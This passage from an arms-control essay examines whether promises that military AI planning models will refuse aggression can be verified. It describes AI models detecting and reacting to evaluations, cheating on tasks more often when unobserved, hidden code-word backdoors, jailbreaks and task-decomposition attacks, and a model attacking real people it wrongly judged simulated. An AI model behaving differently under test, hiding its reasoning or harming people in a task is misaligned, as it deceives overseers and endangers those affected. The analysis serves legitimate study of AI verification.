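Ten failures in 10,000 might be tolerable for a civilian chatbot, but State B is worried about a single invasion plan, and an officer who wants one can keep asking. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, an officer who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting a plan.

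A determined officer would also choose the wording of a request carefully. People who test AI systems look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of wording a request that defeat a model's safety rules. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is an improvement, but a general staff could easily spend several hours on the search, and the testers still found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested.

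Inspectors could lower the upper bound by running more tests. Lowering it to one violation in a million requests would take about three million consecutive refusals. Running that many tests is practical for software but never was for missiles. Making the tests independent is harder. If the 3,000 requests are really 30 scenarios, each worded 100 ways, and the model's answer depends mainly on the scenario, the inspectors have closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

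Inspectors also need to test permitted requests. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect record on forbidden requests, but State A's officers would stop using it. A model that cannot plan at all would also look restrained. Inspectors therefore want to see the model plan a competent defence and then refuse to plan an attack. But governments disagree about what counts as defence. State A may call a strike on massing troops self-defence when State B would call it aggression. The two states would have to agree on the right answer to each test question before they could count violations. Baker and colleagues also warn that a test score may not capture the policy goal behind the test.

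### When the model recognises the test

The 0.1% figure applies only to requests like those in the test. State A keeps secret how its officers word their requests and what documents they attach, so State B's inspectors have to invent the tests. A model may be able to tell an invented crisis from a real one.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its working notes that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*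 (2026) reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not show that the results were wrong. There is less evidence on whether this suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In one audit, Anthropic's investigators found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much.

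A model may behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, an inspector who ran only the test with the benchmark line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of almost five, and running more trials would not have corrected the error.

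The Claude models presumably developed this behaviour without anyone intending it, but State A could produce it on purpose. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest party might recognise test requests from their wording or network address and fake the results. State A could also train its model to refuse every request for an invasion plan unless the request contains a secret code word, which testers would almost certainly not hit upon even with millions of requests.

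A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. A planning model with the same weakness might mistake a real war for an exercise and therefore fail to refuse.

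Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the setting was artificial. State B should therefore count a failed test heavily against the model and give a passed test less weight than the statistics alone would justify.

### Can inspectors look inside?

If inspectors could see why a model refuses, they would not have to rely so much on its answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do, and Anthropic used interpretability tools in the Mythos 5.2 audit. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript. A second model then scored the findings from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had affected a particular choice.

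A score of 6 is one model's judgment of another model from the same company, not a physical measurement like the neutron counts that distinguished an SS-20 from an SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that interpretability methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. A hostile government would presumably be harder to convince than those experts.

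Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers an easier way to look for hidden motives. That evidence is getting weaker as well. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models in AISI's tests was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

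### Restraint with and without a deadline

A model's behaviour can also change with the situation even if it never detects that it is being tested. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received only descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored them on a scale where 125 meant nuclear threats and alerts, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

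Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in the open-ended games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them, and its median peak score was 175. It also lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, its median peak rose to 900, and it won six of eight games. In one, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then on turn 19 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

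The other models wrongly expected GPT-5.2 not to carry out its threats. In two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's history of not following through shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An inspector who had seen only open-ended games would probably have made the same prediction and certified GPT-5.2.

Payne suspects that the restraint came from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, and that it sets a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that. Under pressure, GPT-5.2 still tried to confine its strikes to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached 1,000, the score for all-out war, twice, each time because of an accident.

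The study included few games, and its deadlines came with particular storylines. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines and the storylines cannot be fully separated. No one had trained these models to keep a treaty, and a model trained specifically to refuse aggression might do better. The inspectors would still have to test it under deadlines, on the losing side and after an apparent attack, because State B would depend on its restraint in those conditions. They could never be sure they had thought of every condition that matters.

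### The same weights in a different setting

Even an honest and thorough check covers only the model as it was set up on the day of the test. Once the model is in service, State A can change much of that setup without changing the weights.

Whoever deploys a model can change its prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each request. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model, Mistral-7B, to play eight countries over two simulated weeks, with ten runs for each condition. They scored every action for escalation. With the original prompt of about 1,800 words, the average score was 6.37. When they added a short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate, it fell to 2.76, a drop of 57%. When they instead kept the original prompt and lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's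 choices are, the average fell to 3.33, a drop of 48%.

Elbaum and Panter present this as good news, since an officer with no technical training can make a model calmer. It is also a problem for inspectors, because the weights, and therefore the hash, were the same in every run. If State A shows inspectors its model with the calming instruction in place, anyone with access to the prompt can later delete that instruction, and no check of the weights will detect the change.

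The same answer from a model can have different effects depending on which tools the model has. During the inspection, the planning model may only be able to write text for an officer to read. If State A later lets it send tasks directly to drones, a mistake in its output can launch a drone before any officer reads it. Tools also let the model do things the inspectors never saw it do, such as search for targets or run its own simulations.

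Connected data matters for a similar reason. Many systems look up documents that seem relevant to a request and add them to the prompt. State A's planning model might refuse to plan a strike on a quiet border, then agree once a connected database shows that State B's tanks have crossed it. A lawful planner should behave this way, but the model's restraint then depends on the accuracy of the database, and a sensor error could lead it to plan an unlawful attack.

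Finally, State A will want to update the model itself. Each update produces a new hash and, strictly speaking, an untested model. The two Fable versions reacted so differently to the same line of text that State B could not assume that results for one version apply to the next. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to drop its restraint, often with little data and computing power. If State B can verify which model is running, it will at least notice these changes. It will then have to repeat the tests for every update or persuade State A to keep an old model in service, which no army is likely to accept for long.

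State A could reduce the problem by declaring hashes of the prompt, the temperature setting and the list of tools as well as the weights, and agreeing to report any change. That would stop someone from quietly deleting the calming instruction. But the contents of the database would still change with every new sensor reading, and State A could not declare in advance what officers will ask. Each item State A declares also gives State B's inspectors one more part of the planning centre to examine.

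## How can a state get round a model that keeps its restraint?

Suppose State B's inspectors can test the planning model perfectly, and it refuses every request to plan aggression. State A can still get a plan for an aggressive war from somewhere else, because the promise covers only one component. This is a bypass, in which State A reaches the forbidden result without tricking the model or changing its weights.

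### Every part obeys and the whole does not

The central argument against model-level checks is a point of logic. A property of each part need not be a property of the whole.

Suppose a rule forbids any machine to both choose a target and fire at it. Program P chooses targets but has no connection to a weapon, and program Q fires at whatever coordinates it receives. An inspector who examines each program separately will find that both obey the rule. If someone then connects P's output to Q's input, the combined system chooses a target and fires at it, even though neither program has changed or malfunctioned.

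Spera (2026) formalises the argument in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A system has a set of abilities and some rules, each of which states that certain abilities together produce another. The "closure" of a set is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In Spera's smallest example, the sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not, because together u₁ and u₂ produce a forbidden result, f. If every rule needed only one ability, combining two safe sets would always give a safe set.

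Spera acknowledges that computer security specialists have studied for decades how separate permissions can add up to a dangerous one. Spera also found joint requirements of this kind in 42.6% of 900 recorded non-military tasks in which AI agents used several tools.

Results for a whole system don't automatically carry over to its parts either. State A's fire-control software is there to block launches that nobody has approved, and a pipeline that is safe with it may be dangerous without it. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe too, but the model assumes that adding an ability never takes another one away, which is what the fire-control software is meant to do.

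A check on one part of a system can support a conclusion about the whole, but only with a second proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) sets out how this works for machines that contain a neural network. Engineers have to prove that the network has a particular property, and also that the full system is safe whenever the network inside it has that property.

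The inspectors' tests can at best support the claim about the network, which is that State A's planning model refuses to write a plan for aggression. The claim about the system is that this refusal prevents State A from obtaining such a plan. That could be false even if the model always refuses, because State A might get the plan from its officers or other software, or by dividing up the work.

### Officers can do the work by hand

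If the model refuses to write a plan, an officer can write it by hand, and the next inspection of the model will show no change.

The same applies elsewhere in the pipeline. If the nomination model leaves a building off its list because the building looks like a hospital, a commander with the authority can still order a strike on it.

Closing this route would conflict with the human-decision promise, under which people have the last word on the use of force and so must be able to overrule the software. If State A's officers could not act against the model's refusal, that refusal would block the state's use of force, and governments that insist on human control are unlikely to accept that. A state that makes both promises therefore more or less guarantees that its officers can get round the model.

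Inspectors could ask to see a log of refused requests. If an officer had asked for an invasion plan, the log would show it, and State B would certainly want to know. But the log would not show what the officer did next.

### Other software can do the refused step

Armies rarely depend on a single program. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list seven command systems, four of which were already deployed. The list uses public information from 2019 to 2024, so it probably understates what armies have now.

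A substitute can be decades old. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also mention the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that entered service in the late 1980s. It finds and attacks radars using simple, predictable tracking functions, so a promise about how a language model responds to requests would have no effect on it.

State A could also keep a second, undeclared language model that has no restraint. No check of the declared model, or of the computers it runs on, would reveal the second one.

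A treaty could require State A to declare every model it owns. Owning an undeclared model would then be a violation in itself, but inspectors would still have to find it among all the models State A is allowed to keep. The requirement would also not cover a targeting program whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Such a program is not a model in the sense used here, because nobody trained it, but it may do the same job.

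### No single request shows the purpose

A state can use task decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts that don't individually reveal the purpose of the whole. Much of an invasion plan is ordinary staff work on fuel, weather, bridges and hospital beds, which an army preparing to defend its border also has to do. A model can help with each part while keeping its restraint, because only the people who combine the answers know what they are for.

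This can happen without any intention to deceive the model. Armies often tell officers only what they need to know, so the officer who asks about fuel may believe the purpose is defensive.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that testing models one at a time misses harm that people can do by combining them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) refine this conclusion in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They find that a service can stop a harmful task split across several requests if it can tell which requests come from the same actor. If it can't, it has to let some of these tasks through or refuse many legitimate requests. Judging each request more cleverly does not help, because innocent users make the same requests. They conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable identification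 of users or control over what they do with the answers.

Sun and colleagues assume that whoever runs the service wants to stop the misuse. In State A, the government runs the service and issues the logins, and it is also the user that State B is worried about. Officers at a military headquarters presumably log in under known names, which would help such a defence, but State B could not rely on those logins. It would need its own trustworthy record of who asked for what and where the answers went. To get one, it would have to inspect the headquarters, which goes much further than checking the model.

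### Is safety a property of a model at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harm lies in the linked web page, which the person requesting the email does not have to show to the model. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails at all.

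Their exceptions are outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But whether a plan of attack is harmful depends on the circumstances. A plan to cross a river and seize a town is aggression if State A moves first, but may be lawful self-defence if State B's army has already occupied the town.

Safety engineers came to a similar view much earlier, partly through work on weapons. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, told MIT News that aerospace engineers created the field of system safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles. She added that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that have all met their requirements. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. A gun that is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointed away from the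 shooter, is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall but is not safe to fire there. Leveson thinks engineers still need to understand each component, but that they cannot establish the safety of the whole system that way.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply this tradition to military AI. They object to using general model tests, such as puzzles or attempts to provoke harmful answers, as evidence about particular defence systems. They point out that aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no test exists for a "generic" vehicle. Engineers in dangerous industries likewise write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. A safety case for State A's planning model would have to begin by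 stating what the model is used for, which State A may well want to keep secret.

These authors all write about safety, which is not quite the same as restraint. A weapon can be safe in the engineers' sense, hitting only what its commander intends, and still serve a war of aggression. An airline that discovers a dangerous interaction between two components will want to remove it, whereas State A may be looking for one. The argument applies more strongly to a treaty than to an aircraft, because the state that owns the system may be working against the inspector.

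### What a refusal can still achieve

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models is not useless.

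They also propose measuring the danger of releasing a model by its marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The value of a refusal can be measured similarly, as the difference between what State A can do with the model's help and without it.

That difference may be large if the model supplies a scarce ability. Suppose State A wants to assign drones, routes and times to 2,000 targets, and an officer needs half an hour for each. The work takes 1,000 hours, so 50 officers can finish it in 20. If the planning model could do it in ten minutes, its refusal would delay the plan by almost 20 hours. That delay hardly matters for an attack planned months ahead. But if targets move every hour, the officers' plan would be out of date long before they finished it, so they could not replace the model.

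Getting round a refusal may still take State A extra time and money, and create witnesses. By Nitze's standard, State B has to detect a violation early enough to respond, and an extra day may be enough. Fifty officers are harder to keep quiet than one officer with an obedient program, and some of them may object, resign or talk. I would not rely heavily on this, since general staffs routinely write plans for wars that never happen, and most of the fifty may see nothing unusual in the work.

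A model may also have enough context to judge the purpose of a request. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the user's ability to withhold context, which is easy with an email. A military planner who withholds it will probably get a worse plan, because the model will not know where the enemy is or what the operation is meant to achieve. But State A controls the database, and a false report of an attack by State B could be enough to get the model's help.

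Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards, from hundreds of requests by the same account, than to judge each request as it arrives. A company can review its customers' requests this way. State B can review State A's only if State A hands over complete records, and the attack may be over by the time anyone reads them.

### When does a refusal bind the state?

A model-level restraint binds the state only if no substitute can do the step the model refuses, well enough and in time. The substitute can be an officer, another program, or the same model given the task in pieces.

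Suppose the step requires a result of at least quality Q by deadline T. The model's restraint blocks the step unless State A has a substitute that can meet both requirements. The substitute need not be as good as the model, since State A can still start a war with a slightly worse invasion plan.

The invented example of 2,000 targets gives different answers for different deadlines.

| Refused step | Time 50 officers need | Time available | Does the refusal bind State A? |
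|---|---|---|---|
| Assign 2,000 strikes for an attack next month | 20 hours | Weeks | No |
| Assign 2,000 strikes for an attack tomorrow night | 20 hours | About 30 hours | No, but it uses up most of the time |
| Reassign 2,000 strikes every hour during a war | 20 hours | One hour | Yes, unless other software can do it |

The table shows that the refusal promise gives State B little protection against a surprise attack, which it fears most, because State A can take its time preparing one. The refusal constrains State A most once the war has begun, but by then State A will probably argue that it is defending itself and that its promise no longer applies.

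Jones and colleagues note that an actor gains from combining models only if it could not have produced the result alone. A general staff that can plan an invasion itself does not need to divide the task among models. State A will use whichever route is easiest, so blocking one route may achieve very little.

A shortage of capable models can also end quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies'. A model's refusal may stop constraining State A once another supplier's model is good enough, even though the restrained model and its hash have not changed.

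Inspectors therefore cannot establish the scarcity condition by examining the restrained model. They would need to know how many trained planners State A has, what other software it runs, and how fast both can work. Intelligence services already study the size and methods of foreign staffs, so some of this is easier to estimate from outside than a model's weights. A capable second model running on a few computers would be much harder to find.

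## Can the weapon system be the unit instead?

An attack still needs weapons, no matter how State A gets around its planning model. If no drone can fire without a person's command, it matters much less which program or officer drew up the plan. Checking weapons therefore avoids part of the problem of substitutes.

Weapons are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them, record their serial numbers and watch their owners destroy them, as they have done under treaties for decades. This works best for large systems, because an uncrewed warship or a drone the size of an airliner shows up in satellite images. Small drones such as quadcopters are harder to count, because they can fit in a rucksack and Russia and Ukraine build them by the million.

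### The same drone on two different days

Autonomy in a weapon is largely software. A remotely piloted drone already carries a camera, a computer to keep it stable, a radio and an explosive charge. A pilot watches the video and steers the drone into a tank. A technician can upload a program that recognises tanks in the same video and does the steering instead, without changing the drone's weight, shape or serial number. Inspectors could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the neutrons that came through the canister, but a targeting program has no comparable physical signature.

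A treaty that defines a weapon too narrowly is also easier to evade. Lamberth and Scharre recall that states outlawed poison gas before the First World War, but only gas released from projectiles. At Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban technically allowed. Under a ban on "autonomous drones", State A could register every drone as remotely piloted and keep the targeting program on a memory card.

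### Opening only part of the drone

The most detailed proposal for inspecting a weapon comes from Mittelsteadt, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Mittelsteadt divides a drone into "verification zones", such as the part that releases the weapon, which the owner opens to inspectors, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors assume that AI controls everything in a quarantine zone, so they only have to trace where the weapon's instructions come from. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a drone's software, since any part they skipped might hide an AI program.

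The owner can prevent a quarantine zone from sending instructions to the weapon by leaving out every wire between them, which is called an air gap. Alternatively, the owner can route all instructions through a "checkpoint", a short program that accepts some and blocks others. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send coordinates but block a command to fire.

A successful inspection proves that no closed part of the drone could order a launch on the day it was inspected. Adding a wire or changing a checkpoint afterward would invalidate this. Mittelsteadt also warns that opening code to outsiders makes it easier to hack, and that the parts of existing drones are too interconnected to separate easily, so armies would have to introduce the design gradually in new drones.

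Another weakness is that Mittelsteadt would leave the operating system closed because states guard it closely. An operating system normally controls the memory that other programs use, so a state could rig it to alter the checkpoint while the checkpoint is running. Putting the checkpoint on a separate chip would be much safer.

A quicker inspection would look only for AI chips, the specialised processors that run AI programs efficiently. If the part that releases the weapon has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. This inspection would reveal fewer secrets than reading code, but Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can run AI too, especially on small drones. Finding AI circuits also proves little now about what a drone does, because phone makers build them into standard processors.

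Mittelsteadt suggests several ways to detect changes after the inspectors leave:

- Inspectors can keep a hash of the code in the verification zone and compare it on later visits, or a device on the drone could broadcast a fresh hash from time to time.
- The owner can scramble the code so that it still runs but inspectors cannot understand it, which lets them keep a copy for comparison. In 2021 the best scrambling took about a day to crack.
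- A sensor can record the faint radio emissions of the drone's electronics, called Van Eck radiation, and raise an alarm when the pattern changes.

In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar sensor detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can change the pattern too, and jamming is common in war. If each drone's sensor gave one false alarm every hundred days, a fleet of 1,000 would produce ten a day, and inspectors would soon stop treating each alarm as evidence of cheating.

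### Limits that inspectors can see

Lamberth and Scharre list four approaches, starting with intrusive inspections. For later software updates, they suggest monitoring the software continuously or locking the permitted code into read-only memory or a purpose-built chip. But if State A made a harmless improvement on the eve of a war, an alarm from continuous monitoring might convince State B that State A was breaking the treaty.

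A second approach is to regulate a system's observable behaviour. States could agree on how armed robot ships must behave near other vessels, whatever program steers them. Observing a ship proves how it behaved on that occasion, but a software update can change its behaviour before the next one.

States could also restrict the computing hardware needed for AI. Restrictions work best on training, which can take thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and models spread easily once someone publishes or steals them. A limit on chips might therefore slow State A's development of a new targeting model but would do little to stop it from using one it already has.

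The remaining approach is closest to counting launchers. States would limit physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, even if they are worried about the software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that attack people. A treaty that permitted only "dumb" drones would be hard to verify, so states could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots.

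Several physical limits are possible, and they do different things.

| Limit on the drone | What it prevents | What it still allows | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on-board computer | Running large targeting models on board | Small models, or a large one on the ground | Fit a better circuit board |
| No camera or radar | Finding moving targets by itself | Strikes on fixed coordinates | Fit a sensor, usually visible from outside |
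| Short range | Reaching distant targets | Attacks from near the border or from a ship | Add fuel or batteries, or launch from closer |
| Small payload | Destroying heavily protected targets | Attacks on people and light vehicles | Build a larger drone |
| No firing without a live data link | Attacks after contact is lost | A program giving orders at the other end | Change the software or rewire the firing circuit |

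Limits on range and payload reduce the damage an autonomous drone can do without limiting its autonomy. That may be enough for State B if it mainly fears a surprise attack on its missile bases. The limit on sensors is hard to use because a remote pilot needs a camera just as much as a targeting program does.

A limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the computing needed to run a model on board a weapon fell equally fast, which is far from certain, a limit that rules out a given ability today would have to be ten times lower in two and a half years to still rule it out.

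Making a drone depend on a signal from base seems to be the most direct way to keep it from finding and attacking targets on its own. But an enemy can jam radio signals, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. An inspector can easily see the fibre, but it doesn't show whether a person or a computer is controlling the drone from the other end.

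Hardware limits still have one clear advantage over software limits, which is that they take longer to reverse. State A can send a new program to 1,000 drones almost as easily as to one. If it has to replace a circuit board in each drone, at 20 minutes per drone, ten technicians need about four working days. That may give State B enough time to notice and put its forces on alert, if its inspectors or satellites are watching the right hangars.

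### Checks across a weapon's life

Thomas Reinhold, a German arms control researcher, proposes looking for ways to control military AI throughout its life cycle, not only in the finished weapon. For State A's drone, this might involve five checks.

| Stage | What inspectors examine | What it can prove | How State A could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The army's written requirements | Whether it asked for an autonomous mode | Issue a new requirement |
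| Training | Data and computing records | What the declared targeting model learned to recognise | Train another model elsewhere |
| Testing | Flights on a test range | What the drone did in those flights | Test in simulation or in secret |
| Deployment | The installed software and its hash | Which program the drone carried that day | Upload an update |
| Retirement | The drone's destruction | That this drone is gone | Build another |

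Only the last check gives a lasting result, and it covers a single drone. Combining the checks makes the approach stronger, because State A would have to keep its requirements, training data and test flights consistent with the same lie. The approach also requires far more access, since State B's inspectors would visit design offices and test ranges as well as hangars, and each software update would start a small new cycle of design, training and testing.

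### A gate in front of the trigger

Mittelsteadt's checkpoint suggests a more modest aim. Inspectors could verify one small component, the release gate, and leave most of the drone alone.

1. An officer's console sends the gate a permission for one shot, which names a target area and a time limit and carries a cryptographic signature.
2. The gate checks the signature, so that no other part of the drone can forge a permission.
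3. The gate uses its own clock and position receiver to check that the time limit has not passed and that the drone is in the right place.
4. If every condition holds, the gate closes a switch in the missile's firing circuit. Otherwise the circuit stays open, and the missile cannot launch whatever the targeting model recommends.

The gate is easier to verify because it has so few possible inputs. A gate with 12 yes-or-no inputs has 4,096 combinations, and inspectors could test them all in an afternoon. A targeting model that takes a black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A real gate would be harder to test because its output also depends on earlier signals, but its designers can keep it simple.

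The gate also provides the second proof missing from checks on a model. If every electrical path to the missile runs through the gate, and the gate never opens without a permission, the drone cannot fire without one. The proof holds even if State A replaces the targeting model every week.

Aircraft engineers use a similar arrangement, called run-time assurance. A complicated program flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor tracks its position and speed. If the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, the monitor switches control to a basic backup program. Engineers don't have to prove that the complicated program is always right, so long as they can trust the monitor, the switch and the backup. ASTM International has published a standard for the method, F3269. The F-16 fighter has a related system that compares its flight path with a map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if the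 pilot is about to hit the ground.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor", a gate between a robot's control program and its weapon. It blocks lethal force unless at least one rule in the robot's orders requires the attack and no rule, such as the protection of hospitals, forbids it. This logic is simple enough to check, but applying it requires identifying which buildings are hospitals. The governor relies on cameras and recognition software for that, so inspectors would have to verify those too. A gate is simple to verify only if its conditions concern things it can check directly, such as a signature, a time or a position. Even a position can be wrong if someone sends the receiver false satellite signals.

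### Who holds the key?

The best-known release gates are the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting these locks, called permissive action links, to nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries in Europe. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, and later versions of the lock shut down after too many wrong attempts. The locks guard against thieves, allied troops and American officers acting without orders, but they do not restrain the president, who can order the release of the codes.

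State A's gate has the same limitation. State A can use it to show State B that a drone will not fire without State A's permission, but State A can give permission for a war of aggression. State B would be much safer if it held a second key. Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor missiles based in England this way from the late 1950s, each holding a key. But they were allies facing a common enemy, and no army would give a rival the power to stop its weapons from firing.

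Inspectors also have to find out whether an officer read the evidence before signing or a program signed every nomination automatically. A gate can check that a permission came from the right console, but it can't detect this difference. Requiring a person to press a physical button for each shot would help, although someone could rig a cheap motor to press it.

The terms of the permission matter as well. If an officer opens the gate for a whole valley for an hour, the drone chooses what to hit there. A treaty could require separate permission for each target, but some defences cannot work that way. A ship under attack by several missiles at once may have seconds to shoot them down, so navies would demand an exception.

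Even a sound lock on a weapon works only if its owner uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that for years the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. A foreign inspector who examined only the lock could not have determined who was right.

A gate can also be bypassed or removed. If it is a separate box, a technician can run a wire around it, and seals would reveal this only at the next inspection. Designers can make removal harder by building the gate into the weapon so that taking it out destroys the firing circuit. This is practical for an expensive missile, but much less so for a small drone that soldiers assemble in a workshop and arm by taping explosives underneath.

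### What the Pentagon requires of itself

American policy does not require a gate of this kind. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

Some of the directive's engineering rules come closer to something an inspector could check. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses contact with its operator, it must not choose and attack new targets. Autonomous weapons must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or ask for further instructions. The directive also calls for safeguards against tampering and controls that let trained operators switch functions on and off.

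Its review by senior officials also exempts weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if operators supervise the weapons and can step in. Military planners therefore already treat missile defence as a case where a person cannot approve every shot.

The directive gives State B very little to rely on. It binds only the Defense Department, which can rewrite or cancel it without another state's consent. The department does not have to show its test results or legal reviews to a foreign government, though an American negotiator could still offer some of them as evidence. The rule on lost contact would suit a joint demonstration, in which an inspector could cut the link in flight and watch what the drone does. The result would hold only until the next update.

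### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main international talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. One protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre point out that this rule depends on a laser's intended use and sets no limit on its power. A ban on drones "designed" for autonomous attack would be harder to verify, since the design may exist only as a file.

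A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the type of target in advance. A drone permitted to find and attack targets in a valley for an hour would therefore count as autonomous.

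The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Among other measures, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that a weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. A release gate could enforce several of these limits. But the draft has no provision for inspections, declarations of weapons or any other form of verification. States would review, test and investigate their own weapons. The draft encourages them to exchange practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily, and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

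One draft paragraph would have given arms inspectors more to check, including factories and stockpiles, which they already know how to inspect. Under it, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and were to destroy any kept for training once they were no longer needed. A United Nations (2026) transcript of the 3 September session records that the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

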